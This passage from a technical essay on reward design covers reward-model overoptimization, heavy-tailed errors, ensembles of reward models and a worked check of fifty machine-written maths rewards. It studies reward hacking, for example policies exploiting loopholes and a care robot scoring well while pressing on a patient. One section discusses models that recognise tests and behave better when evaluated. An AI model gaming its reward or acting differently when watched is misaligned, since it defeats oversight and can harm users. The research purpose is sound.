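In this example, the winner's score is too high but its true value is still good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that this holds whenever true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves. Its formula for the expected true value is the shrinkage formula from earlier, with the error's variance in place of the luck variance. The expected true value rises by a fixed fraction of each extra point of score, so more optimisation never lowers it.

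That changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The table compares the two cases, with a standard deviation of 1 for the true values and 1.73 for the errors. The heavy-tailed errors follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard choice for data with occasional extremes.

| Score | Expected true value, bell-curve errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
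|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

When a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a moderately high score is good evidence of quality, but a very high one mostly indicates a huge error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that as the score rises without limit, the expected true value falls back to the average for untrained behaviour, provided the errors are independent of the true values and have much heavier tails than the true values do.

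Developers often try to prevent this by penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point, usually measured by KL divergence. The divergence is zero when the trained policy gives each output with the same probability as before, and it grows as those probabilities change. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors in the reward can make this penalty ineffective. If a reward overrates some answer by 1,000 points, a policy that gives the answer once in 1,000 attempts gains one point on average while hardly changing.

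Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict human preferences, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Reward programs could have heavier tails. A term such as 1 divided by the distance to a target has no upper limit, so a robot that gets its gripper close enough can earn more from that term than from the rest of the task. Capping the term fixes this, but caps cause problems when extremes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent. Financial returns are themselves heavy-tailed, and if the agent's rewards are capped, a loss beyond the cap is penalized the same no matter how large it is.

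Light-tailed errors aren't enough if the size of the error depends on the behaviour. In another of their examples, the reward is exact for very good and very bad behaviour and noisy only for mediocre behaviour. It is right on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores all go to mediocre behaviour with a large positive error.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Goodhart's law describes the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully for language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked how the gold reward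 changed.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve on values of *n* up to 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the curve than a good fit alone.

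Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at about the same distance. A KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping early. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in gold reward, so the researchers attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

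These experiments used GPT-3 models, but newer work supports the general picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the designer allows. The expected best of *N* luck scores also grows with the square root of a logarithm, and Aouad and colleagues liken reward optimisation to picking the best of many random draws with an imperfect judge. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) by only about 40%. So a designer who wants to train much further has to collect vastly more data, or accept that the extra training will exploit errors.

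The formula fitted well, although a plain logarithm did nearly as well for the smallest reward model. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers, so they didn't test whether the formula holds when a policy is trained and starts to write new kinds of answers.

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a robot policy trained in a simulator using only a reward model's outputs as feedback. When those outputs pulled the policy away from the true task, further training made it less successful.

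### Why low average error is no guarantee

Designers usually check that a reward has a low average error on recorded behaviour, but after training what matters is regret, the gap in true value between the best available behaviour and the one the policy settles on.

Suppose 1,000 equally common behaviours have true values between 0 and 1. A reward function scores 999 of them exactly but gives the last one, whose true value is 0, a score of 10. Its average error is only 0.01. A policy that learns to maximise this reward will choose that last behaviour every time, so if the best behaviour has a true value of 1, the regret is 1, the largest possible.

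A guarantee does exist, but it needs much more than a low average. Call the best behaviour *y*\*, the one with the highest reward *ŷ*, and the reward's error on a behaviour *e*. Because the reward rates *ŷ* at least as highly as *y*\*, the gap in true value can't exceed the two errors combined. If every behaviour has a probability of at least *p*<sub>min</sub> in the data, those two errors can't be large without raising the average error ε:

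$$\text{regret}\;\le\;|e(y^*)|+|e(\hat y)|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}$$

In the example, this gives 0.01/0.001, or 10, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.0001. The bound is useless for a language model. If an answer has 100 tokens and each token has just ten options, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible answers, and the least likely has a probability of at most 10<sup>−100</sup>.

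Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same gap between data and training in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human preferences. In each case, the reward correlated with the true goal under a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, where higher average speed (the reward) went with shorter commutes (the goal). Once they trained a policy on the reward, the correlation broke down and the true result was worse than the base policy's.

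One remedy is to penalise a policy for reaching situations that the base policy rarely reaches, rather than just for choosing different actions. This improved the true reward in every environment tested. The penalty has to be stronger when the chosen reward correlates weakly with the true reward under the base policy, so a policy trained on a poor reward can't safely move far from the base policy.

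### Testing a reward with and without training

If recorded behaviour can mislead, how much does a test without training tell a designer? The evidence is mixed.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained each of four small language models three times with each of 13 reward models. They compared each reward model's ranking accuracy, the share of examples in which it scored the preferred answer highest, with how much the true reward improved after training on it. Another reward model stood in for the true reward. The rank correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, each correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.3, but if ranking accuracy strongly predicted the results of training, the correlations across the four language models should have been higher.

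Part of the reason is that some errors do no harm. If a reward scores two bad answers incorrectly but puts both below the policy's current average, training still discourages both. Other errors can help, such as giving no credit to mediocre answers. If a model already gives mediocre answers far more often than excellent ones, rewarding them can keep it giving them for a long time. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once and gave half a point for each. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one. With a reward that gave no points for partial success, which looks less accurate, it learned both.

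Leaving the harmless errors out of the accuracy score usually made it a better predictor of training results, but the correlations stayed below 0.4.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model's score on the benchmark was a good guide to how well it would pick the best of several finished answers. For reinforcement learning, the score was helpful but not enough. Training results could be much worse if the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, even when it had the top score.

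*RoboReward* (2026) reports a more favourable result, a strong correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of the robots trained on it. Its reward models all learned from the true reward of the same simulated tasks, which may be why the correlation was so strong.

In Muslimani, Du and colleagues' *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, without being able to train a policy as they worked. Six saw a score for how well their reward's ranking of recorded landings matched an expert's. Policies trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see the score. The standard errors are about 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. An earlier study of 11 practitioners,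 *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, found that the same score made people 41% more successful at picking rewards that trained good policies.

Tests on recordings are still worth running because they can rule out a reward without a training run. In *Position* (2026), reward models for robots agreed with people on only 52% to 62% of pairs of tool-use attempts, when guessing would give 50%. That is enough to reject those models for that task. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the recordings usually don't include the behaviour that training will produce.

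### What people saw in high-scoring robots

A designer can also train the policy and watch it. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two members of the team rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which search method produced each one. They rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did so the way they expected). The table shows the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmarks' scores.

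| Benchmark | Clips | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax (care of a patient) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

It is easy to see whether a robot arm has opened a drawer, but success was less obvious in the humanoid tasks. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, yet the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. To check whether training was to blame, BIRD tested two simple hand-written policies. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained ones. The fault therefore lies in the reference reward, which gives high scores to movements other than walking and crawling.

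The scratching robot mentioned earlier, which pressed on its patient with over 3 kilonewtons, is a more serious case because it scored well on a reference reward that includes terms for contact force. It did poorly on the benchmark's second reward, which is meant to reflect human preferences. A second measure can therefore reveal problems that the first one misses, provided somebody checks it before choosing.

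The study is small, and its numbers should be read cautiously. Both raters were authors who knew its purpose. On the few clips they both rated, their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. HumanoidBench contributed just two tasks, so its interval is too narrow. The team chose clips to cover a range of scores, so nine in 67 doesn't estimate how often a search goes wrong. The nine high scorers also weren't unusual, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids were the lowest possible. And a strange gait may not matter to someone who only needs the robot to arrive. But a single policy that scores well and injures a patient is enough to show that the score can't be the only basis for a choice.

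### Markets react too

Prices in a backtest don't respond to a strategy's orders, but real orders move prices, an effect called price impact. If a strategy's expected gain is 0.3% per trade, buying 1,000 shares may barely affect the price, while buying 100,000 might raise it by 0.4% and turn the gain into a loss. Crowding, when many funds trade on the same signal, has a similar effect and may have contributed to the decline of published signals.

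Before trading a backtested strategy at full size, traders can therefore try it with a small amount of real money. This trial reveals fees, delays and orders that nobody fills. Because small orders hardly move the price, it can't show what happens at full size. It also can't show what happens after rivals find the same signal.

So finance does have experience with measures that change when people act on them, which weakens the objection. But an important difference is that a trader's returns eventually drop as the stake increases, while a policy's score rises as it adapts to a flawed reward.

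### Training briefly and inspecting the result

Briefly training a policy on the chosen reward and inspecting what it does is the closest match to a small live trade. This will catch a reward from which the policy learns nothing and any loophole that is easy to find. As with a small trade, though, the worst problems may appear only at full scale.

The reinforcement-learning curve shows that a short run can be badly misleading. Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes and only β differed. The table applies their formula to two invented rewards, both with an α of 0.5. The weaker one has a β of 0.25 and the stronger one 0.15.

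| Distance *d* from the starting policy | True gain, weaker reward | True gain, stronger reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.29 |
| 8 | −0.16 | 1.50 |

The two rewards are tied when training stops at a distance of 1, but by a distance of 8, the weaker one has made the policy worse than it was before training. Successive halving, which drops candidates after short runs, would have chosen between them by chance.

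Shang and colleagues proved for a simplified policy that reward errors on very rare outputs make almost no difference over a limited training time, which is reassuring for a designer who plans to stop early. But the result covers only outputs rarer than a certain threshold, and that threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. A loophole that a policy initially uses once in a million attempts may therefore come to dominate its behavior in a long run, even if it had no visible effect in a short one.

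At least one training run should go somewhat beyond the intended length. The designer can save versions of the policy along the way and score each one with a measure that played no part in the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the other measure levels off or falls, the policy has probably started to exploit errors in the reward, and the last version saved before the two measures diverged is a safer choice. The designer doesn't need to know what the loophole is, but the second measure must have different errors from the reward, and two measures built from the same sensor readings may fail together.

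Inspection also works better if the designer chooses what to watch. If a policy uses a loophole in 2% of episodes, a random sample of 20 episodes will miss it two times in three. Sorting the episodes by reward and watching the top 20 is much more likely to reveal it, since the policy learned the loophole because it raises the reward. The designer should also log forces, speeds and other quantities that video doesn't show.

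### Behaviour that nobody measures

Unlike a trading strategy's returns, whether a policy behaved as its designer intended often goes unrecorded. Gao and colleagues point out that even their gold reward leaves out one source of error, the gap between the labels people give and what they want. For example, a person may prefer a wrong answer because it looks careful.

Having a model judge the behaviour doesn't remove this problem. In the BIRD study, Claude Opus 5 also rated how well robots completed their tasks. Among high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. The benchmark score is unreliable, so some of that gap may come from errors in the score. But the judge agreed least with the score among the best policies, from which a search makes its final choice. The judge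 also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and this was noticed only when people watched the videos.

### Tests that a policy can recognise

Running a backtest doesn't change past prices, but a language model may be able to tell an evaluation from real use, for instance by its neat wording or implausible scenario, and behave differently. Gao and colleagues left out cases in which a policy manipulates the measure it is scored on, because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do it. They warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models.

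Suppose a policy recognises 90% of test scenarios as tests and behaves well in all of those, but misbehaves 20% of the time in the rest and in real use. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%, a tenth of the rate in real use. Running ten times as many scenarios of the same kind would only make the 2% estimate more precise. A reward search makes this worse because it compares candidates by their test results, so a reward that halved misbehaviour everywhere, from 20% to 10%, would rank below one that produced this policy.

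This can happen without deliberate deception. If all the training episodes look like tests, a policy can learn good behaviour that depends on test-like features and doesn't carry over to ordinary use. A designer can check for this by adding typical signs of a test to half of a set of records of real use and comparing the policy's behaviour on the two halves. A difference would show that the test results aren't a reliable guide to behaviour in ordinary use, but finding none wouldn't rule out dependence on some other cue that the designer didn't vary.

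The most direct check is a limited release with close monitoring, just as a trader tests a strategy with a small amount of real money. But the trader risks only the firm's money, while a badly trained model can harm the people who use it, even in a limited release.

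## Keeping one winner or combining several

A reward search usually keeps one winning reward function, while traders combine many weak signals into one score for each stock. Losing one signal out of fifty hardly hurts a portfolio, but it can ruin a portfolio that depends on that signal alone.

### Pools of weak signals

The signals in a pool have to differ from one another. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From Feedback Loops to Policy Updates*, point out that a new formula may add little if it closely resembles ones the trader already has. Miners therefore cap the correlation between signals. Tu and colleagues set their cap at 0.3, while Wang and Ventre allow almost 0.8.

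A short formula shows what the cap is worth. Suppose *N* signals on the same scale each have an IC of *c*, and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The IC of their average is:

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}}}$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the average, which is below 1 because the signals partly cancel out. Fifty uncorrelated signals with ICs of 0.02 would have a combined IC of 0.141. If the signals had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their combined IC would be only 0.036, and adding more signals could not raise it above 0.037.

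The trader also has to choose the weights. Tu and colleagues tried two methods. One gave every formula the same weight, after reversing those that predicted the wrong direction. The other selected up to 20 formulas each day by their past record and set the weights by regression. Regression can give overlapping formulas less weight, but it can also fit noise more easily. The daily selection was also fragile, because rounding differences between two computers could change which formulas passed. These changes typically moved a pool's IC by 0.005 to 0.010, when the ICs were only 0.03 to 0.04. Wang and Ventre compared equal weights, IC-based weights and a regression, and none was best for every mining method.

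### How much averaging reduces error

The same expression describes errors. Suppose *N* estimates each have an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum consists of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

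If ten estimates each have error variance σ² and their errors are uncorrelated, their average has error variance 0.10σ². If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.55σ², and adding more estimates can never bring it below 0.5σ². In general, averaging *N* estimates with pairwise correlation ρ reduces variance as much as averaging *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is about 1.8 for these ten.

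Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven model families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

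The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. (Kohli identified the best judge from the same answers, which flatters it slightly.)

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are combined. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model in place of people. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

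Using the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers gave results up to about 30% better than using a single reward model, and up to about 75% better with noisy labels. With noisy labels, though, averaging the five scores eventually led to worse choices as the number of candidates grew. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented this. In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced the decline in quality, but stopping it completely also required a small KL penalty. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times as large, and it limited the policy's improvement.

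Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch, turned each into five reward models, and compared ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining with ensembles whose members didn't. They used single reward models and both kinds of ensemble to choose among summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with one that didn't.

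Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. In the data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, while a policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries without numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so averaging couldn't remove them.

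Coste and colleagues' experiments probably gave more favourable results partly because the larger model both labelled the training data and judged the outcome. If that model scored long answers too highly, length would have counted as quality in the results.

A more recent experiment also found a limited benefit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths questions, and five judge models scored them. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the questions, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge and about 3% for an answer picked at random. But 37% of the questions had at least one correct answer among the 32, so averaging the scores failed to select a correct answer for most of those questions.

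Averaging the judges' scores made the winning scores much less inflated. It also picked slightly better answers than a typical single judge, but its lead over the best judge was within the margin of error. None of the more elaborate methods clearly beat the plain average, though 120 questions are too few to detect small differences.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge gives lists an undeserved extra point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists were a point better. To tell the two cases apart, the designer needs an outside measure of quality.

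### Why one bad reward can do more harm than one bad signal

If a trader averages ten uncorrelated signals, each with an IC of 0.02, the combined signal has an IC of 0.063. If one of the ten is pure noise, the combined IC falls by a tenth, to 0.057.

Suppose a designer averages ten rewards that each give a robot 1 point for tidying a room. One of them has a bug that gives 20 points for spinning in place, and the other nine give nothing for it. Spinning scores 2 points on average and tidying scores 1, so the policy learns to spin. One bad reward can therefore determine everything the policy does, whereas the bad signal has only a fixed share of the trader's portfolio.

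Capping each reward at 1 point reduces the average for spinning to 0.1. The policy may still spin if it can do so without tidying any less, but the bug can no longer outweigh the other nine rewards. Rescaling alone isn't enough if the designer bases the scale on recordings in which the robot never spins.

Training a separate policy on each reward and combining the policies' outputs is closer to holding a portfolio. With maths questions, for example, ten policies could vote on the answer, and a policy that had learned to exploit a loophole would have only one vote. But this takes ten times as much compute to train and run, and it doesn't suit tasks such as moving a robot arm, where averaging two good movements can produce a bad one.

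A combined reward is a new candidate, so the designer has to test it with new training runs even if each member did well on its own. Choosing the members can bring back selection bias, because there are about 2.1 million ways to pick five rewards out of 50. A rule set in advance, such as averaging the top five, adds only one candidate.

### Mean, minimum or variance penalty

The table compares three ways to combine ten rewards. Eight of the rewards give answer A a score of 1, and the other two give it −1. All ten give answer B a score of 0.5.

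| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 0.50 | B |
| Mean minus a quarter of the variance | 0.44 | 0.50 | B |

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

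Here *r*ᵢ is the score from reward *i*, and a smaller β means more caution. The result approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks toward zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With few rewards and a small β, this shortcut can be very inaccurate. For answer A with β = 0.1, it gives −2.6, which is lower than any of the ten scores, while the full formula gives −0.84.

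The mean is a sensible choice when the rewards have mostly separate errors, every term has a cap, and the KL penalty is strong.

Taking the minimum makes sense when each reward checks something essential. A care robot must reach the patient and also keep its force below a safe limit, and a high score on one shouldn't make up for failing the other. The minimum also protects against a reward that scores a behaviour too highly, as long as at least one other reward scores it correctly. But a single low score determines the result, so one broken program that always returns −1 would leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Eisenstein and colleagues generally found the minimum worse than the other rules.

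The variance penalty is a compromise that suits rewards whose scores are usually similar for good behaviour and different for behaviour that exploits a loophole. It needs a reasonable number of rewards, because with only five the estimated variance is typically off by about 70%. It also discourages good behaviour that only some of the rewards score highly.

The minimum and the variance penalty both require scores on a common scale. Reward models trained on comparisons learn only how answers to the same question differ, so each model can have its own zero point. Different zero points don't affect which answer has the highest mean, but they make the minimum meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by training their models to keep scores centred on zero. A designer with reward programs can rescale each program's scores using the same set of recorded attempts.

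None of the three rules helps when all the reward functions score the same behaviour too highly, because the mean and the minimum are then both high and the variance is close to zero.

### Rewards written by one language model

Reward programs written by one language model probably share many errors because they come from the same prompt and environment code. If the model misunderstands a variable, the mistake can appear in every program that uses that variable. The model is also likely to overlook the same loopholes each time.

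The evidence for this is indirect. The BIRD team found that machine-written rewards covered a narrow range. In alpha mining, Zhang, Jia and colleagues say that large language models keep reusing familiar patterns of operators. In FactorBench, three agents built on the same language model produced formulas that resembled each other more than they resembled those of most other methods, although the typical correlations were below 0.1.

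Using several language models helps, but perhaps not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate. One pair with no publicly known connection agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models' error rates on false claims are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, this happens with probability:

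$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%.

Their experiments used 15 open models and read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgments, shared mistakes rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A designer shouldn't add a weaker reward just because a different model wrote it.

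### Measuring shared errors

A designer can estimate how many independent rewards a set is worth by adapting Kohli's method:

1. Collect pairs of attempts at the task, including some by policies trained on these rewards.
2. Have people, or a program that can check success exactly, decide which attempt in each pair is better.
3. For each reward, mark a 1 for every pair in which it prefers the worse attempt and a 0 for the others.
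4. Correlate the marks for every two rewards, average the correlations to get ρ, and calculate *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

The designer needs to correlate the rewards' errors rather than their scores, because two perfect rewards would have perfectly correlated scores. The labels in step 2 also have to be reliable, because a wrong label makes every reward that judged the pair correctly appear to share an error. Afrin and Shihab show how large this effect can be when the designer measures errors by subtracting a noisy quality rating from each score. If the noise in the rating is as large as the rewards' own errors, ten rewards with independent errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.5. The designer can avoid this by getting two independent ratings and correlating one reward's errors under the first with another's errors under the second.

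Researchers can find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake, even if the researcher doesn't know which claim is true.

A similar test for rewards is to change an answer in a way that shouldn't affect its score, such as padding it or turning it into a list. Any reward that then scores the answer higher is wrong, and if all ten do, combining them won't correct the error. This test finds only the errors the designer thinks to look for. Gorbett and colleagues' test has limits too, because it misses cases in which both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one. It caught between 5% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the models and data.

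## A worked check of fifty machine-written rewards

Ahmadi and colleagues' search for a maths reward is a good case to try these methods on because they reported their failures as well as their successes, ran control experiments, and checked the winning reward for reward hacking.

### The search and its winner

Kimi K2, a language model from China, wrote the 50 rewards in five rounds of ten. Its prompt included 20 questions with answers from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. From the second round on, the prompt also listed every earlier reward with its score and asked for ideas not covered by those rewards.

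Ahmadi and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for 500 steps on each new reward together with three fixed "base rewards" for correct answers and tags. They ranked the new rewards by the trained model's F1 on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions.

Training on the three base rewards alone gave an F1 of 0.609, and the best of the 50 additions raised it to 0.787. The winner, `thinking_steps_count`, ignores the answer and counts the lines in the model's reasoning:

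| Non-empty lines of reasoning | Points |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 or more | 3 |

The base rewards keep this rule from outweighing correctness. With perfect formatting, a correct answer with no reasoning earns 7 points in total, while a clearly wrong answer with three lines of reasoning earns 6.5.

Three other rewards sound reasonable but ruined the model. One gave a bonus for correct answers with at most 30 words of reasoning, and the model learned to write almost no reasoning and then guess (F1 0.059). Another deducted a point if the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, to stop the model from copying it, so the model learned to avoid the right number (F1 0.105). The third rewarded reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, which cut off the working on harder problems (F1 0.172).

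### What the score measures

Ahmadi and colleagues chose F1 because they wanted to balance correct answers against correct formatting. In their setup it doesn't do this. They count each question as correct, wrong or unreadable, and F1 is twice the number correct divided by twice the number correct plus the other two. Since the three counts add up to all the questions, F1 depends only on the share correct, *a*:

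$$F_1=\frac{2a}{1+a}$$

An accuracy of 64.9% gives an F1 of 0.787, and 43.8% gives 0.609, both of which match the published figures. F1 and accuracy therefore rank the rewards in the same order, and an unreadable answer lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong one. The gain of 0.178 in F1 corresponds to a gain of 21 percentage points in accuracy.

### How much of the gain could be luck

Each of the 50 rewards got one training run. If their scores differed only by noise, the best of the 50 should be about 2.3 standard deviations above average. Ahmadi and colleagues retrained only their best ensemble, a combination of five rewards, which scored 0.795, 0.789 and 0.771 on three seeds. Those scores have a standard deviation of about 0.013, so luck should add about 0.03 to the top score. The average candidate scored about 0.61, almost the same as the base rewards alone, and the best candidate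 beat that average by six times as much as luck would explain.

This calculation leaves out the luck of which questions are in the test. With 1,319 questions, that adds a standard error of about 1.3 points of accuracy, or 0.010 of F1. Even if this error were independent for each reward, the allowance for luck would rise only to 0.037. (The published interval for the best ensemble's F1, 0.756 to 0.832, is about twice as wide as the interval for its accuracy implies, but even the wider one is far above the baseline.)

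The seed noise is a bigger uncertainty, because three runs can agree by chance. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the uncertainty on two tasks was larger after 20 seeds than after three, because the first three happened to agree. The true standard deviation across seeds here could be up to six times the estimate, or 0.08. The luckiest of 50 rewards would then gain about 0.19 by chance, enough to explain the whole result. But Ahmadi and colleagues also trained four other ensembles of five or more rewards for 500 steps, and all four scored between 0.782 and 0.789. Such close scores would be very unlikely if the noise for ensembles were near 0.08.

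Single rewards may be noisier than ensembles. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained three other small models on GSM8K with two seeds per setting. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.08 to 5.55 points of accuracy. With a standard deviation of 5.55 points, the luckiest of 50 runs would gain about 13 points, which is a large part of the 21 points but not all of it.

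All of these estimates assume that chance differences between scores follow a bell curve, and the scores of the 50 rewards don't appear to. Most were between 0.55 and 0.65, while six were above 0.75. Perhaps whether a run picks up a useful habit within 500 steps depends partly on chance. If every run had a 12% chance of picking it up, whatever reward was added, a search over 50 rewards would produce about six high scorers, as this one did. A single run on the base rewards would then probably not pick up the habit, and the baseline would look weak.

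The ensembles are good evidence against pure chance. All five large ones and both retrained runs landed in the high group. If each had a 12% chance of landing there, all seven would do so less than once in a million tries. The selected rewards therefore have some effect, at least in combination. The evidence for the winner on its own is thinner, but three more runs would be enough to test whether chance explains its result, since all three would score high by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

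Being the best of the 50 means much less. The top four rewards scored 0.787, 0.786, 0.783 and 0.779, so a new seed could easily reorder them. Single runs can be badly misleading. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward gave effects from −0.070 to +0.110 on a measure of how much the policy's actions depended on its reasoning. That variation was larger than the difference between the two rewards being compared.

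Shrinkage doesn't help much here. It would barely change the winner's score, but only because the three disastrous rewards account for most of the spread among the candidates. Their scores don't show how the good rewards differ from one another.

### A test set that guided the search

Scores on the 1,319 test questions were used to rank the candidates, give Kimi K2 feedback between rounds, and choose the rewards for most of the ensembles. The final results were then reported on the same questions. In a three-tier split, these questions would belong to the search tier.

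GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, and 500 training steps at a batch size of four use at most 2,000 of them. Ahmadi and colleagues could have ranked the rewards on 1,000 of the unused questions, without giving up any training data, and saved the test questions for the final evaluation.

The damage is probably small. Kimi K2 saw at most 40 overall scores, because the fifth round was the last, and it saw no results on individual questions. A rule that counts lines is also too simple to encode much about particular questions. But the same 1,319 questions can't show whether the winner works on other kinds of problem, and the search used only one model, learning algorithm and training length. Ahmadi and colleagues say that the reward code depends on their tags and on numerical answers, so most other benchmarks would require rewriting parts of it.

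### Better answers or better formatting

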